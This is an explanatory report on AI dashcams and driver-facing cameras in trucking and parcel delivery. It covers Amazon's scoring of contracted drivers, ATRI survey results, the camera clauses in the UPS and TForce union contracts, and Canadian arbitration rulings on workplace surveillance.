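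In May 2026 a judge accepted a settlement of the case over the union's objections, and Amazon did not have to admit that it jointly employed the drivers, Campbell (2026) reported in *Contested Amazon Joint Employer Deal Gets Judge's OK*. FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it’s a joint employer* treated this as a major victory. Eidelson (2026), in *What Trump Delivered for Amazon*, emphasised that President Trump had put a former Amazon lawyer in charge. The union asked for permission to appeal, and the docket for NLRB's *Amazon.com Services, LLC and its agent Amazon Logistics, Inc* (2023) still showed the case as open after a status report in July 2026. For now, Amazon can set the camera rules without a legal duty to bargain with the drivers over them.

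### How a safety rule becomes a tool of control

Before cameras, a supervisor might have seen a driver roll through a stop sign once a year, during a ride-along. Software can check every stop, which makes a rule written for occasional enforcement much stricter. A driver who passes 60 stop signs on each trip and stops fully at 99% of them would still collect 60 events per 100 trips, more than the 50 that Amazon allowed for a "fantastic" score. Stricter enforcement can be a good thing, since people cross at those stop signs.

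Fastening a seat belt dozens of times in one neighbourhood slows deliveries, and drivers told Vice that they also faced steep quotas. Some delivery companies had even encouraged drivers to switch off an earlier safety app, Mentor, so that they could finish on time. In its letter to Murphy, Amazon disputes that the pace is unreasonable, saying that routes include time for breaks and that more than 90% of drivers finish earlier than planned. Most drivers can easily follow all the rules if Amazon is right. Otherwise, they must choose between breaking safety rules and missing quotas, and the company can penalise them for either.

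The device overwrites footage that nobody uploads, so a driver who wants to show what happened before a clip began has to act while that footage still exists. Amazon and the contractor can request footage for an investigation and disclose it in insurance claims and lawsuits, including to the opposing side.

Contracting separates the people who set an alert threshold from the driver who takes the blame. Amazon can say it only scores the contracting company, and that company's owner can say the threshold comes from Amazon. Both may be right, but the driver still has nobody to argue with who can change the rule. Two contractors in Portland, Oregon, ended their contracts with Amazon in 2021, and their lawyer cited the cameras as one form of unreasonable control over their businesses.

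Once a camera is in the van, a company can use it for new purposes at little extra cost. Amazon planned to record which drivers were wearing masks during the pandemic, then dropped the idea. Its current notice covers safety, identity checks, mapping, fraud investigations and compliance with its contracts.

Amazon announced smart glasses for its delivery drivers in October 2025. Jacobin reports that the glasses show delivery instructions in the wearer's view and turn on when the van is parked, and that some contractors have begun training drivers to use them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* that customers will not be able to opt out of having their homes photographed. Amazon says surveillance was never the intent. The glasses could make deliveries safer by letting drivers look up from their phones, but they would also create a record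 of the part of the job that the van's cameras miss.

### Levy's argument about trucking

In *Data Driven* (2022), a book about long-haul truckers and electronic monitoring, Cornell University sociologist Karen Levy argues that the monitoring serves company control as much as safety. Truckers drive tired largely because they earn by the mile and often get little or nothing for the hours they spend waiting at loading docks. Electronic logging devices don't change those incentives.

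Levy also shows that carriers can use the device they must install under the government's safety rules on driving hours to track location, speed, fuel and braking as well. A dispatcher once had to rely largely on the driver's word about traffic, weather or tiredness. With live data, the dispatcher can point out that the driver has two legal hours left and should keep going, and the driver's word counts for less even though he still knows best how tired he is.

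The Amazon case fits Levy's argument because the scorecard mixed safety with other measures of performance, and the cameras did not themselves change the number of packages on a route. But Levy's main evidence concerns logs and fleet-management systems, whereas an AI camera can catch a driver watching a video at 60 mph. Neither pay by the mile nor a tight schedule forces a driver to do that, and the alert can prevent a crash even if the employer also wants more control.

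Her argument is strongest against how Amazon uses the data after an alert. Amazon could have kept the spoken warnings and coaching without counting every event towards a contractor's weekly bonus. It would reply that money makes contractors take safety seriously. The collision figures may support that, but they can't separate the effect of the scoring from that of the alerts, because Amazon introduced the two together.

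### Is a recording fairer than a supervisor's impression?

Employers have a good argument that cameras can make discipline fairer. A supervisor without a recording relies on memory, gossip and customer complaints, and may have favourites or prejudices. A camera applies the same threshold to every driver and leaves a clip that somebody else can check. Netradyne says that its software also records good driving, and its *Amazon Relay carriers* promotes "full-context scoring" as feedback that drivers trust. In an example from FreightWaves, a driver brakes hard because somebody opens a car door into the lane. An older system records only the braking, while Netradyne's can also identify the cause.

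This is an advantage for a careful driver with a hostile boss. Top Priority Logistics makes the same case, telling its drivers that the camera "is on your side when you drive correctly".

But the same threshold is harder for some drivers to meet than for others. Amazon's 2021 formula divided following-distance events by trips and did not account for traffic, so a driver in Los Angeles, where cars often cut in, had to meet the same limit as one in rural Kansas. A supervisor who knew both routes might have allowed for the difference, though perhaps unfairly.

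The fairness argument also depends on someone watching the clip before the company penalizes the driver. Fortune quoted an Amazon driver who said the camera had recorded a colleague as being on the phone when he was scratching his beard. The violation was disputed, and a viewer could have seen the mistake in a few seconds. Without the video, the driver would have had only his own account to counter the software's record.

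## What do drivers gain and lose?

A driver-facing camera can clear a driver of blame for a crash or wake one who is nodding off. It also films drivers in their workplace, which for long-haul truckers is also where they live. Most evidence about how drivers weigh these benefits against the loss of privacy comes from a survey ATRI published in April 2023.

### The ATRI survey

Of the 2,100 drivers surveyed, 650 were using a driver-facing camera at the time. Those 650 gave the cameras an average approval of 2.24 on a scale from 0 to 10, according to FleetOwner's *ATRI identifies ways carriers can improve driver-facing camera approval* (2023). Wendt (2023), in *Research*, reports how they rated the cameras' help in lawsuits, and Overdrive's *New research confirms truckers' disdain for driver-facing cameras* (2023) reports the privacy ratings.

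| What drivers rated | Average out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Road-facing camera, overall (current users) | 8.19 |
| Driver-facing camera, overall (current users) | 2.24 |
| Driver-facing camera, help in lawsuits (current users) | 4 |
| Driver-facing camera, protection of privacy (current users) | 1.73 |
| Driver-facing camera, protection of privacy (never used one) | 0.78 |

Drivers accept cameras that film the road. Alex Leslie of ATRI said in CCJ's *How drivers, legal experts and insurers feel about driver-facing cameras* that road-facing cameras were also unpopular at first and gained approval as drivers saw the benefits. Driver-facing cameras might gain approval the same way, but unlike road-facing cameras, they film the driver.

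Current users rated driver-facing cameras more than twice as high as did drivers who had never used one. ATRI concludes that experience improves approval. That may be true, but drivers who hate the idea can also avoid carriers with cameras or quit when the cameras arrive, so they aren't counted among current users. ATRI would have to survey the same drivers before and after installation to show that they had changed their minds.

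The most hopeful result is that approval was 87% higher where carriers used footage to coach drivers, train new ones and improve their safety programmes. These carriers may also treat drivers better in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. Approval was also very low to begin with. Even if drivers at carriers that did none of these things had given the average score of 2.24, an 87% increase would raise it only to about 4.2.

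Drivers gave event-based recording 22% higher approval than continuous recording and rated it 21% better for improving safety. But event-based cameras scored 1.86 on privacy and continuous ones 1.58, so saving less footage does little to ease privacy concerns. Leslie reports that new drivers' approval was 31% higher. If that gap lasts, average approval could rise as older drivers retire, even if carriers change nothing.

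ATRI also asked drivers what would make the cameras more acceptable, and 77.5% offered no suggestion. The suggestions included letting carriers view footage only after a crash (18.8%) and turning the camera off when the truck was not moving (16.7%). Trade articles reported these figures as shares of all drivers, but the ten published shares add up to exactly 100%, so they are almost certainly shares of the suggestions. If so, the most popular suggestion came from about 4% of the drivers surveyed.

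ATRI began collecting updated feedback from drivers and carriers in June 2026, according to FleetOwner's *ATRI launches surveys on onboard safety technology adoption among carriers and drivers* (2026). The results did not appear to be public in early December. ATRI's separate 2026 crash study collects its data from carriers, so it will not provide updated driver feedback.

### The cab is also a bedroom

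A long-haul trucker may sleep, eat, change clothes and phone home within a few feet of the camera for weeks at a time, while an office worker can leave a workplace camera behind at the end of the day. One driver in the ATRI survey, quoted in Truckers News' *Privacy a top concern for truckers' dislike of driver-facing cameras* (2023), pointed out that landlords can't put cameras in tenants' homes to check that they are following the rules.

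Leslie told CCJ that drivers often keep the engine running while parked to heat or cool the cab or the cargo, so a camera that comes on with the engine could film someone asleep. Some drivers told ATRI that cameras had switched on at random or that managers had asked them about footage from their time off. According to Wendt, ATRI called these cases rare, while FleetOwner wrote that "numerous" drivers described being questioned this way. A driver who has heard one such story may not trust a privacy setting, and many drivers asked for a shutter they could close by hand.

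Audio recording can be as intrusive as video. A driver for the Canadian trucking company Trimac complained to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada about his dashcam, which recorded continuously, and he was particularly concerned about the audio.

Workers who go home at night seem to mind monitoring less. Linxup's *77% of Fleet Drivers Say the Benefits of Safety Technology Outweigh Privacy* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 267 American field-service workers, such as plumbers and electricians, in which 77% said the benefits of fleet safety tools outweighed privacy concerns. Linxup sells those tools, and the question also covered GPS tracking, so the figure doesn't measure approval of driver-facing cameras alone.

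Many private motorists accept driver-facing cameras. For *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 American owners of Subarus with a camera that watches for distraction and drowsiness, and 87% drove with it on most or all of the time. These owners can turn the camera off, and no employer scores them. That suggests truckers' low ratings have as much to do with who receives the images as with being watched by software.

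### Women and the staff who watch the clips

Women rated the cameras' protection of their privacy 34% lower than men did, and their overall approval averaged 1.98, compared with 2.27 for men. Given the combined average of 2.24, only about one in ten of the 650 current users, or roughly 65 people, would have been women. The direction of the gap is believable, but its exact size is uncertain.

Several women told ATRI that employees who reviewed the footage had watched them voyeuristically, commented on their appearance or sexually harassed them. ATRI's survey was not designed to measure how often this happens, and women who fear retaliation may not report it.

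Drivers, lawyers and insurers in the survey all wanted to limit access to clips mainly to safety managers. That would keep clips from dispatchers and executives, the people drivers least wanted to see them. But it would not have stopped the harassment these women described, because the harassers were staff whose job was to review footage. Drivers also can't easily tell who has opened a clip, or how often.

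Some women may still value a camera as protection. In Linxup's survey, 91% of women thought the benefits of safety tools outweighed the concerns, compared with 75% of men, and women were more likely to choose "protection if something goes wrong" as the biggest help in their daily work. Few of those workers would sleep in their vehicles. Shchedrina's *Survey finds female truck drivers in US satisfied with work-life balance* reports that only 31% of women in a December 2025 survey of truckers said they always felt safe sleeping in the truck. A woman who feels unsafe there might want a record of anyone who broke in but not want a stranger at head office to watch her sleep.

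### Clearing the driver

A Tesla sideswiped the truck Donna Benson was driving, and the Tesla driver told police that Benson had left her lane. She told Overdrive that the officer was going to ticket both drivers but ticketed only the Tesla driver after she showed him the dashcam video. The video came from a road-facing camera, as it did in the magazine's other example of a trucker who avoided blame.

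ATRI's legal experts and insurers also estimated how often footage helps or harms the driver, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

| Type of footage | Clears the driver | Shows the driver was negligent |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-facing, lawsuits | 49% | 39% |
| Driver-facing, insurance claims | 52% | 38% |
| Road-facing, lawsuits | 63% | 36% |

If these impressions are right, a driver who already has a road-facing camera gains less from adding a driver-facing one. The driver-facing view matters most in disputes about the driver's own behaviour. If a motorist falsely tells the carrier that a trucker was texting, only footage from inside the cab can disprove the claim.

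Drivers value that protection. Geotab's *87% of Professional Drivers are Ready to Embrace In-Cab AI Coaching* (2025) reports a survey of 3,514 lorry and van drivers in seven European countries. It found that 92% had concerns about in-cab cameras, and the same share would overlook those concerns if footage could prove they were not at fault in a collision. The second question covered only footage that helps the driver, and nobody can know in advance whether it will.

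How often drivers benefit is harder to establish. In Linxup's survey, 44% said dashcam footage or GPS data had helped them or a coworker in a claim or legal dispute. Because that includes coworkers, several colleagues could be describing the same crash. Wendt reports that truckers who had been through a lawsuit with driver-facing footage viewed the cameras more positively, but drivers who lost their jobs because of footage may have left trucking before ATRI could ask them.

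### Warnings, with and without a record

A fatigue alert directly helps drivers, who are the most likely to die if they fall asleep at the wheel, and it doesn't require the employer to keep any video. In Geotab's survey, 87% of drivers said they would be more comfortable with instant audio coaching than with driver-facing video stored for later review. The drivers were only comparing two options, and someone who disliked both could still prefer the audio coaching. The result therefore doesn't show that drivers are ready to "embrace" AI coaching, as Geotab suggests.

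Alerting only the driver gives up some of the safety benefit, since drivers in the fatigue research described earlier had fewer fatigue events when a manager was also notified. A driver might reasonably accept a 3 a.m. phone call telling them to pull over but object to the same fatigue event appearing in a performance review.

Monitoring may also make some people drive worse. One trucker told ATRI that a new camera "put my stress level through the roof" and made them the least safe driver they had ever been. Another felt nervous about being watched even when doing nothing wrong. These accounts are consistent with the NIOSH trial, in which coached drivers took fewer risks on average, because an average can improve while a few drivers get worse. Bell and colleagues' results don't show how many did.

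### The same footage in court

A driver gave ATRI an example, quoted in Transport Topics, of how a driver-facing camera could turn a clear case into an argument about fault. In this scenario, another vehicle runs a red light and hits a truck. The road-facing camera shows that the truck had a green light, but the driver-facing camera shows the trucker taking a drink at the moment of impact.

Most of ATRI's legal experts (88%) preferred event-based cameras because continuous recording creates a long archive that an injured person's lawyers can search for old lapses, and 42% had seen a continuous camera capture damaging information at least once. Event-based recording also carries a risk, because the lawyers can ask a jury why the carrier chose to record so little.

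Coaching records can also become evidence. If a carrier repeatedly coaches a driver about phone use and the driver then crashes while on the phone, the records can suggest that the carrier knew about the danger and failed to fix it. If they show improvement, they help the defence. The legal experts warned against recording every radio adjustment as an incident, because a list of trivial events can look like a pattern of negligence. False alerts have the same effect if nobody removes them. If a supplier mistakes a wallet or a beard for a phone, the error could appear years later among the driver's past "phone" events.

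The experts surveyed recommended keeping crash footage until the legal deadline for suing has passed, usually two years, and regularly deleting video that shows no incident. This protects both the carrier and the driver. But the experts were defence lawyers, company lawyers and risk specialists, so the survey leaves out people hit by trucks. An old clip may be an injured motorist's only proof that a carrier ignored a driver's dangerous habit.

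Drivers may not get to see the footage. Only 40% of the legal experts and 39% of the insurers thought drivers should have access to it, compared with 47% of drivers. A driver without access has to rely on the carrier to find and save the clip that would clear them, even when the carrier would rather settle quickly.

### Refusing, covering the lens and leaving

Some drivers refuse to use driver-facing cameras. Ron Henrie, a trucker who owns his vehicle, told Overdrive that he would not install one even if it lowered his insurance costs and always blurred his face. In the magazine's survey of 377 truckers, most of whom could choose their own equipment, the cameras scored 2 out of 10 for benefit, the lowest of any technology rated. About 1% of owner-operators used one.

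Employees have less choice, so some cover the lens. Drivers at one carrier in Hickman and Hanowski's trial did this, as did some Amazon drivers, and an American labour case concerned a driver who covered the camera at lunch. Covering the lens protects privacy immediately, but the camera then records nothing that could clear the driver, and the employer may treat covering it as misconduct.

Drivers may also resist because they doubt the employer's promises. CDLLife's *Fired fuel truck driver sues over whistleblower retaliation, in-cab monitoring* reports that a driver named Garcia has sued Figueroa, a California employer. Garcia alleges that Figueroa told drivers the cameras were mainly for investigating accidents and not for routine monitoring, then used AI video analysis to monitor them continuously and covertly. These claims remain allegations. Some drivers in the ATRI survey wanted legally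 binding contracts or outside auditors to prevent this kind of change.

Poor communication makes the problem worse. In Teletrac Navman's *Mobilizing the Future of Fleets Report* (2026), a survey of 600 people at fleets in four English-speaking countries, 20% said management introduced the technology with little or no communication. Worry about monitoring was the most common complaint, at 45%. But 60% of those whose coaching included video and data called the feedback fair and consistent, compared with 46% of those whose coaching did not. This may be because fleets that share video have better managers, though it also makes sense that drivers prefer to see what they are accused of.

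There is little direct evidence on how the cameras affect turnover. One driver told ATRI that the camera led them to buy their own truck, and 49% of the fleet managers in a 2025 Linxup survey called driver resistance a major challenge, according to Work Truck. In Linxup's 2026 survey, 76% of workers said their employer's approach to safety influenced whether they stayed, but the cameras could have encouraged them either to stay or to leave. None of these surveys counted resignations. A carrier that installs cameras one depot at a time to measure their effect on crashes could also compare resignations at depots with and without them.

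Even a clear rise in resignations might not last as cameras spread, because drivers would have fewer camera-free carriers to move to. Overdrive reports that a lawyer named Taylor was asked at a session for women truckers whether an inward-facing camera is an invasion of privacy under the law. Taylor replied that employers may make bad decisions if they break no specific law, and that "the courts aren't HR departments". Drivers who cannot sue or find a camera-free job have to get their employer to change its rules, which is difficult to do alone.

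## What have unions won through contracts and grievances?

American unions have had success in stopping employers from using camera footage to punish drivers, but much less in controlling what the equipment can do. The clearest example is the parcel company UPS, where the Teamsters union bargains for about 340,000 workers. The union's 2023 contract bans driver-facing cameras, but UPS vans carry Lytx units that monitor the driver with a component UPS calls a sensor.

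### The trial in Texas and Oklahoma

UPS tracked its drivers closely long before it tried cameras. An Oklahoma City driver wrote in Tempest, a left-wing magazine, that the vans record their location, how often they reverse and how long the driver takes to open the door after switching off the engine.

According to *Language Needed to Protect UPS Drivers from Spy Technology* (2007), published by Teamsters for a Democratic Union, a dissident group inside the union, UPS fired driver Ron Revels over an electronic record of his lunch break. Revels, who had 21 years' service, had entered a one-hour lunch in his handheld device, then cut the break short because he was going to miss deliveries to businesses. At the time, union negotiators were proposing contract language against discipline based on the company's next round of tracking technology.

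UPS later put Lytx DriveCam units in its vans at four centres in Texas and Oklahoma. In a statement quoted in FreightWaves' *UPS testing of telematics tools draws ire of union dissident group*, the company said an in-cab sensor monitored driving habits and sounded an alert, but had no video or audio capability. It said an outward-facing camera recorded the road for use in accident claims and safety education.

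Dennis Taylor, who directed the union's package division, passed on UPS's assurance to local officials and asked them to report any verifiable evidence against it. Ken Paff, TDU's national organiser, called that response weak. TDU started a petition and argued in *UPS Installs On-Truck Surveillance Cameras* that the DriveCam had a driver-facing camera that could record video and sound. An employer could set it to save clips after a trigger, record continuously or stream live.

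TDU was describing what the product could do, and UPS was describing how it had set up its own units. Later evidence favours TDU's account of the hardware. UPS wrote in a letter to Teamsters Local 776 that it had disabled audio and inward-facing video recording, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *UPS using AI surveillance cameras from Lytx to monitor drivers*. This suggests that the devices had both functions, although the units in the trial may have been a different model.

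According to TDU, the contract then in force stopped UPS from dismissing a driver based solely on technology but allowed lesser discipline. SHRM, a human resources association, reported that removing surveillance cameras from the trucks was one of the union's main demands in the 2023 negotiations.

### Article 6, Section 6

The contract from those talks runs until 31 July 2028. Its rules on cameras and discipline are in Article 6, Section 6 of the Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023).

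UPS may not discipline an employee based solely on GPS, telematics or any successor system that tracks the employee's movements. The old rule protected only drivers, and only against dismissal. The new rule keeps an exception for dishonesty, defined as an intent to defraud the company. A driver who misremembers what the technology recorded is not dishonest for that reason alone. For any other offence that would justify dismissal, UPS needs direct observation or other corroborating evidence.

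The word "solely" still allows managers to follow up on telematics data in person. If the data shows a van moving while the seat belt is unfastened, a manager can't punish the driver on that record alone, but can watch the driver the next day and act on what he sees. According to the Teamsters' summary of the deal, UPS must give a driver 24 hours' notice of a supervisor's ride, with the reason. That rule may not apply to a supervisor watching from the pavement.

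Under the next paragraph, UPS may not issue a warning notice based solely on tracking data unless it has already counselled the employee about an identical infraction, such as an earlier seat-belt violation. That implies UPS can issue the notice after the second violation, but the opening sentence rules out all discipline based solely on the data. The negotiators probably widened the opening sentence, which used to cover only dismissal, without rewriting the text after it. An arbitrator may have to decide which sentence applies.

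The camera rules are stricter. UPS may not equip vehicles with inward-facing cameras, record sound or video in the cab, or use forward-facing footage for discipline. The word "solely" does not limit these rules, and they make no exception for dishonesty. Because the rule on forward-facing footage covers only discipline, UPS can still use that footage in accident claims, and nothing in the section stops drivers from using it to clear themselves.

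UPS must also disable every function of any driver-facing camera, including monitoring, and give the union's package division evidence of this on request. That requirement makes sense only if the negotiators expected some vans to have such a camera despite the ban.

A separate exception covers driver-facing sensors. UPS may use them to sound in-cab alerts about distracted driving. It may also use them to find coaching opportunities while a driver is in Integrad, its training programme, or in the 30-day qualification period. It may not use them at any stage of a disciplinary process. It also may not disqualify a new driver solely on the basis of sensor data, though that wording lets the data count alongside other evidence.

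If a driver with 15 years' service looks down at a phone, the device may beep, but no manager should hear about it. If a driver in their second week does the same, a supervisor may raise it in coaching and later count it, with other evidence, against keeping that driver.

### What the union told its members

Sean O'Brien, the Teamsters' president, told members that "UPS cannot use data from any type of technology to discipline drivers," according to Solomon's *UPS must negotiate with Teamsters before introducing new technologies*. His statement is accurate for road footage and sensors but overstates the contract's protection against telematics.

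The Teamsters also told members in their summary that UPS would use driver-facing sensors only to train new drivers, but the contract allows the sensors to sound alerts for all drivers. TDU, which usually criticizes the union's leadership, also reassured drivers in a Q&A that the sensors record no data and provide none to management. But a supervisor can't coach a new driver on an alert without learning that it happened.

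O'Brien also presented the new rules on introducing technology as a major gain, because under the old ones "the company could just implement". UPS must now give written details of a proposed change and meet the union at least 45 days before introducing it, where practical. The union can take unresolved questions to the grievance procedure, but it has no outright veto.

The sensor clause may be too narrow, because it covers alerts "related to distracted driving" and doesn't mention fatigue. The trade magazine Imaging and Machine Vision Europe reported that Lytx was promoting the safety gains from its fatigue detection while UPS drivers disputed its use. On a strict reading, the clause would bar UPS from using the sensor to wake a driver who is nodding off, although the company could argue that a sleeping driver is also distracted. The union might want to settle this in the next contract.

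### Is the sensor a camera?

Two complaints followed the contract, one about how managers use the sensor and the other about whether it should be in the van.

In *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors*, TDU reports that managers in some areas are calling experienced drivers into the office over sensor alerts, and it urges members to file grievances. It gives no numbers or locations. TDU accepts that the sensor is allowed, and it repeats Lytx's assurance that the devices in UPS vans do not record audio or video.

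In a letter to Local 776 quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, UPS states that since September 2023 the sensor has given audible alerts "to the driver only" and that UPS has disabled the associated data, so it doesn't appear in the Lytx portal where a manager would look. If so, a manager at a desk couldn't know which drivers had set off an alert.

TDU's reports and UPS's letter can't both be accurate for the same depots on the same settings. Managers may have learned of the alerts some other way, perhaps by riding along. UPS may also have set the system up differently in different places, as it would need to if it wanted to coach new drivers from sensor data. A log of who opened what in the portal would probably settle the question. The World Socialist Web Site also reports that workers have claimed on social media to have seen managers viewing footage, but says the claims are unverified.

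Wayne Adkins, a Teamster at UPS, makes the second complaint. He took several Lytx units apart for a grievance and found that the inward and outward sensors were both CMOS image sensors, the type in phones and digital cameras. He also found that Lytx repeatedly calls the inward one a camera in its patents and documents. The World Socialist Web Site, which reported his findings in December 2025, is a campaigning site that accuses the Teamsters' leaders of selling out their members. Its conclusions about the union need caution, but anyone with a unit can take it apart to check his hardware findings.

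Technically, Adkins is right that the device is a camera, because it captures images through a lens. He can also cite the ban on "monitoring of in-cab activities", since a device has to monitor drivers to alert them to distraction.

His case is weaker as a reading of the contract. Arbitrators generally try to give every clause some effect, and the negotiators specifically permitted driver-facing sensors that detect distraction. If every sensor able to do that is a banned camera, the permission covers nothing. Adkins would have to show that the clause referred to some other kind of sensor, or that the union agreed to it without knowing what the device was. The second argument is harder to make because TDU had publicly called the same product a camera before the 2023 talks.

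The complaint about office visits looks easier to win. UPS is allowed to use sensor data for coaching only during training or qualification, so calling in an experienced driver over an alert would break the rule, whatever the device is called. The union would have to prove that the manager relied on the sensor.

As of early December 2026, no ruling or settlement appeared to be public in Adkins's grievance or in any grievance over the office visits. Grievance panels rarely publish their decisions, so the parties could have resolved some cases privately. The process is also slow. If a lower panel deadlocks over national contract language, the case goes to a national committee with equal numbers from the company and the union. If that committee also deadlocks, the case goes to an arbitrator, who has six months to offer a hearing date.

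### TForce covers the lens

TForce Freight, a trucking company that UPS used to own as UPS Freight, signed a much blunter agreement with the same union that summer, covering about 7,800 workers. The Teamsters' *NMTFFA Tentative Agreement* (2023) allows a direct comparison with UPS.

| | UPS | TForce Freight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-facing camera | UPS may not install one and must disable any that is present | The company may not install one and must cover any inward lens |
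| Driver-facing sensor | UPS may use it for distraction alerts and to coach new drivers | The company may not install "body motion sensors" |
| Road-facing footage | UPS may not use it for discipline | The company may not use it for discipline "under any circumstances" |
| GPS and similar data | Not enough alone for discipline, except for dishonesty | Not enough alone, except for imminent danger, dishonesty or recklessness that causes a serious accident |

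UPS Freight had already agreed not to install inward cameras or use outward ones for discipline, according to TDU. The new contract added the physical cover (Teamsters, *TForce Tentative Agreement Highlights*, 2023). Members ratified the deal, and Trucking Dive reported that the union presented the camera rules as part of a ban on "invasive technology".

A cover is a better safeguard than a setting because the driver can see it. A TForce driver who finds the lens uncovered immediately has grounds for a grievance. A UPS driver looking at the Lytx unit can't tell whether it is recording, sounding private alerts or sending data to a manager. But TForce drivers may not alter a camera, so they have to wait for the company to cover the lens.

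The cover also blocks any alert that depends on seeing the driver, so the camera can't detect a TForce driver nodding off. The union gave up that possible protection in exchange for a rule that is easy to enforce. UPS drivers may be better protected on the road if their alerts work and stay private.

TForce's tracking rule is more sensible about danger than UPS's because it lets the company act on data alone when a driver puts other people at imminent risk, while UPS makes an exception only for dishonesty. But TForce's ban on using camera footage has no exception for danger. Read literally, it would prevent the company from using road-facing video to discipline a driver who ran a red light and killed someone, even if the video were the best evidence. The company could still rely on witnesses and the police report.

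A 2022–2026 national agreement covering 3,500 Teamsters at DHL allowed outward-facing cameras but required the company to disable audio recording and driver-facing cameras, Teamsters for a Democratic Union reported. UPS followed the same approach in 2023, when it promised to switch driver-facing cameras off rather than remove them. Both contracts contain the phrase "disabled and rendered inoperable".

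### Where contract language works and where it fails

Contracts control discipline well because discipline leaves a record. A manager has to give a reason in a letter, and the union can challenge the evidence if the case goes to a hearing. At TForce, the company must also issue discipline within ten days of learning about an incident, or within about 30 days for an accident. Most past discipline stops counting towards heavier penalties after nine months. These rules don't mention cameras, but they make it harder to build a case from a year of minor clips.

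A conversation leaves much less of a record than formal discipline does. A manager who says "I hear you've been on your phone" may not have disciplined the driver, but the driver now knows that somebody is watching. The UPS contract has a separate remedy for harassment, and according to the Teamsters' summary, the maximum penalty rose in 2023 from three days' pay to five.

The equipment is harder still to control because an employer can change how it works without touching it. For example, according to a guide on a RoadEazy help site, each organisation using a newer Lytx system decides whether to enable the in-cab alerts. A steward who inspects a van can see what hardware is installed but learns little about its settings.

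A camera described as "disabled" may still collect data about the driver. According to the World Socialist Web Site, one Lytx patent lists several ways to block the inward view, partly to address union objections. One is a shutter. Another blocks images that people could view but still lets software capture data such as the geometry of the driver's face. UPS could describe a camera set up that way as disabled.

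UPS's duty to provide evidence should help, but the contract doesn't define what counts as evidence, and only the national package division can demand it. A letter from UPS is weak evidence. Test drives in randomly chosen vans, repeated after each software update, would be stronger. The union could ask for them without new contract language, although UPS might argue that it had already done enough.

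A promise not to use the cameras for discipline is often the easiest limit to win because the employer gives up little at first. YRC, a freight company, made this promise when it installed front-facing cameras that saved video from eight seconds before an incident to four seconds after. A union memo presented the cameras as a way to reduce accidents and clear drivers, but Teamsters for a Democratic Union warned that a tool introduced on those terms could later change. Once the cameras are in its trucks, an employer can ask for looser terms in the next contract.

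### Drivers without a union

TDU's advice column *Management is installing new cameras in our trucks* suggests a clause that bans discipline based on camera footage or, failing that, one that requires an eyewitness to confirm what the footage shows. It also warns that a broad management-rights clause can undercut a union that tries to bargain over cameras mid-contract. Non-union drivers have no union contract to which they could add such clauses.

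Drivers without a union contract have the company's camera policy instead, which the employer wrote and can usually rewrite. Most American employees can also be dismissed without just cause, so a manager who breaks the policy may face no consequence outside the company. The camera supplier's privacy settings help only while the fleet leaves them on. Amazon's contracted drivers have a further problem because Amazon sets the camera rules but denies that it employs them.

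Non-union drivers can complain together or use whatever privacy law their state provides. In Canada, unions have also asked arbitrators to strike down cameras as unreasonable when the contract doesn't mention them, but non-union drivers can't use that route.

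## How have Canadian arbitrators and courts separated safety monitoring from surveillance?

Canadian arbitrators have generally let employers use cameras that detect dangerous driving and save short clips of it, provided the employer can show a real risk. They have ruled against cameras that film people on their own time and against letting managers browse footage of ordinary driving. In these cases, arbitrators often decide what the equipment may do, something American unions have found hard to control by contract.

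### Why Canada has so many rulings

Canadian employers may make workplace rules on their own, but the rules must be reasonable, even on subjects the contract doesn't cover. Arbitrators call this standard the KVP test, after a 1965 award. It is still current, and Massicotte (2026) restated it in *Syndicat canadien de la fonction publique, section locale 4041 et Air Transat*, an airline dispute. Unifor (2023), a large Canadian union, advises that unions can always file a grievance against a policy the employer imposed alone.

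Quebec workers are also protected by the province's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms, which binds private employers as well as the government. Section 4 protects dignity, section 5 protects private life, and section 46 guarantees fair and reasonable working conditions. Quebec and British Columbia also have privacy statutes that cover private companies. Ontario has no such statute, so a union there depends more on its contract and on earlier arbitration awards.

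Canadian arbitrators publish many of their awards, while the American panels that hear UPS grievances rarely do. Arbitrators in Canada can therefore compare a camera with those in earlier cases, although each award binds only the employer and union involved.

### The reasonableness test

The wording varies between cases, but arbitrators keep returning to four questions, and the employer has to answer them:

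1. Is there a real problem?
2. Does the camera help to solve it?
3. Would something less intrusive work?
4. Does the benefit outweigh the harm to workers' privacy?

The first question is the most disputed. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on random alcohol tests that Irving Pulp & Paper had imposed at a paper mill. It held that a dangerous workplace did not by itself justify the tests, and that the employer also had to show a heightened risk, such as signs of a general drinking problem. Irving had not done so, and the arbitration board had rated the expected safety gain as uncertain to minimal. The Court left room for random tests where they are a proportionate response. Beaulieu (2016), in *Syndicat des travailleurs et travailleuses de Sysco-Québec-CSN et Sysco Services alimentaires*, applied the decision to truck cameras.

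In a 1999 case at Bridgestone/Firestone, Quebec's Court of Appeal held that an employer must have reasonable grounds before it starts watching a worker, and cannot rely on what the surveillance later finds to justify it.

### The Coach Canada award

On 28 August 2025, arbitrator Francine Lamy decided a grievance by bus drivers at Coach Canada, a Montreal-based company. The decision was an arbitration award, although Canadian HR Reporter's headline, *Quebec court draws hard line between legal and illegal employee monitoring*, attributes it to a court.

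In 2023 the company had replaced its older cameras with Samsara units on every bus. One lens filmed the road, and the other filmed the driver from head to knees, with sound, from when the engine started until 15 minutes after it stopped. According to *AI-enabled Monitoring Systems in Vehicles*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, the supplier's servers kept the video for 90 days. The company could view any of it, even if there had been no incident, and could watch a live feed for up to ten minutes per bus per month.

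When the software detected tailgating, running a red light, phone use or an unworn seat belt, it isolated a clip of two to ten seconds. Samsara's staff checked the clip and sent the company only confirmed incidents.

The union objected to several features of this system, and Lamy upheld the grievance in part.

| Feature | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI detection of safety incidents, with short clips | Allowed | The company has a legal duty to carry passengers safely, transport authorities supervise it closely, and its drivers operate heavy vehicles |
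| Live video of the driver | Banned | The software already flagged safety problems, and the company did not show why it also needed a live feed |
| Stored cab video unrelated to any reported incident, which designated staff could open at will | Banned | Managers could monitor drivers for any purpose without reasonable cause |
| A photo of the driver on the vehicle-location page, updated every two minutes | Banned | The company showed no rational link to preventing incidents |
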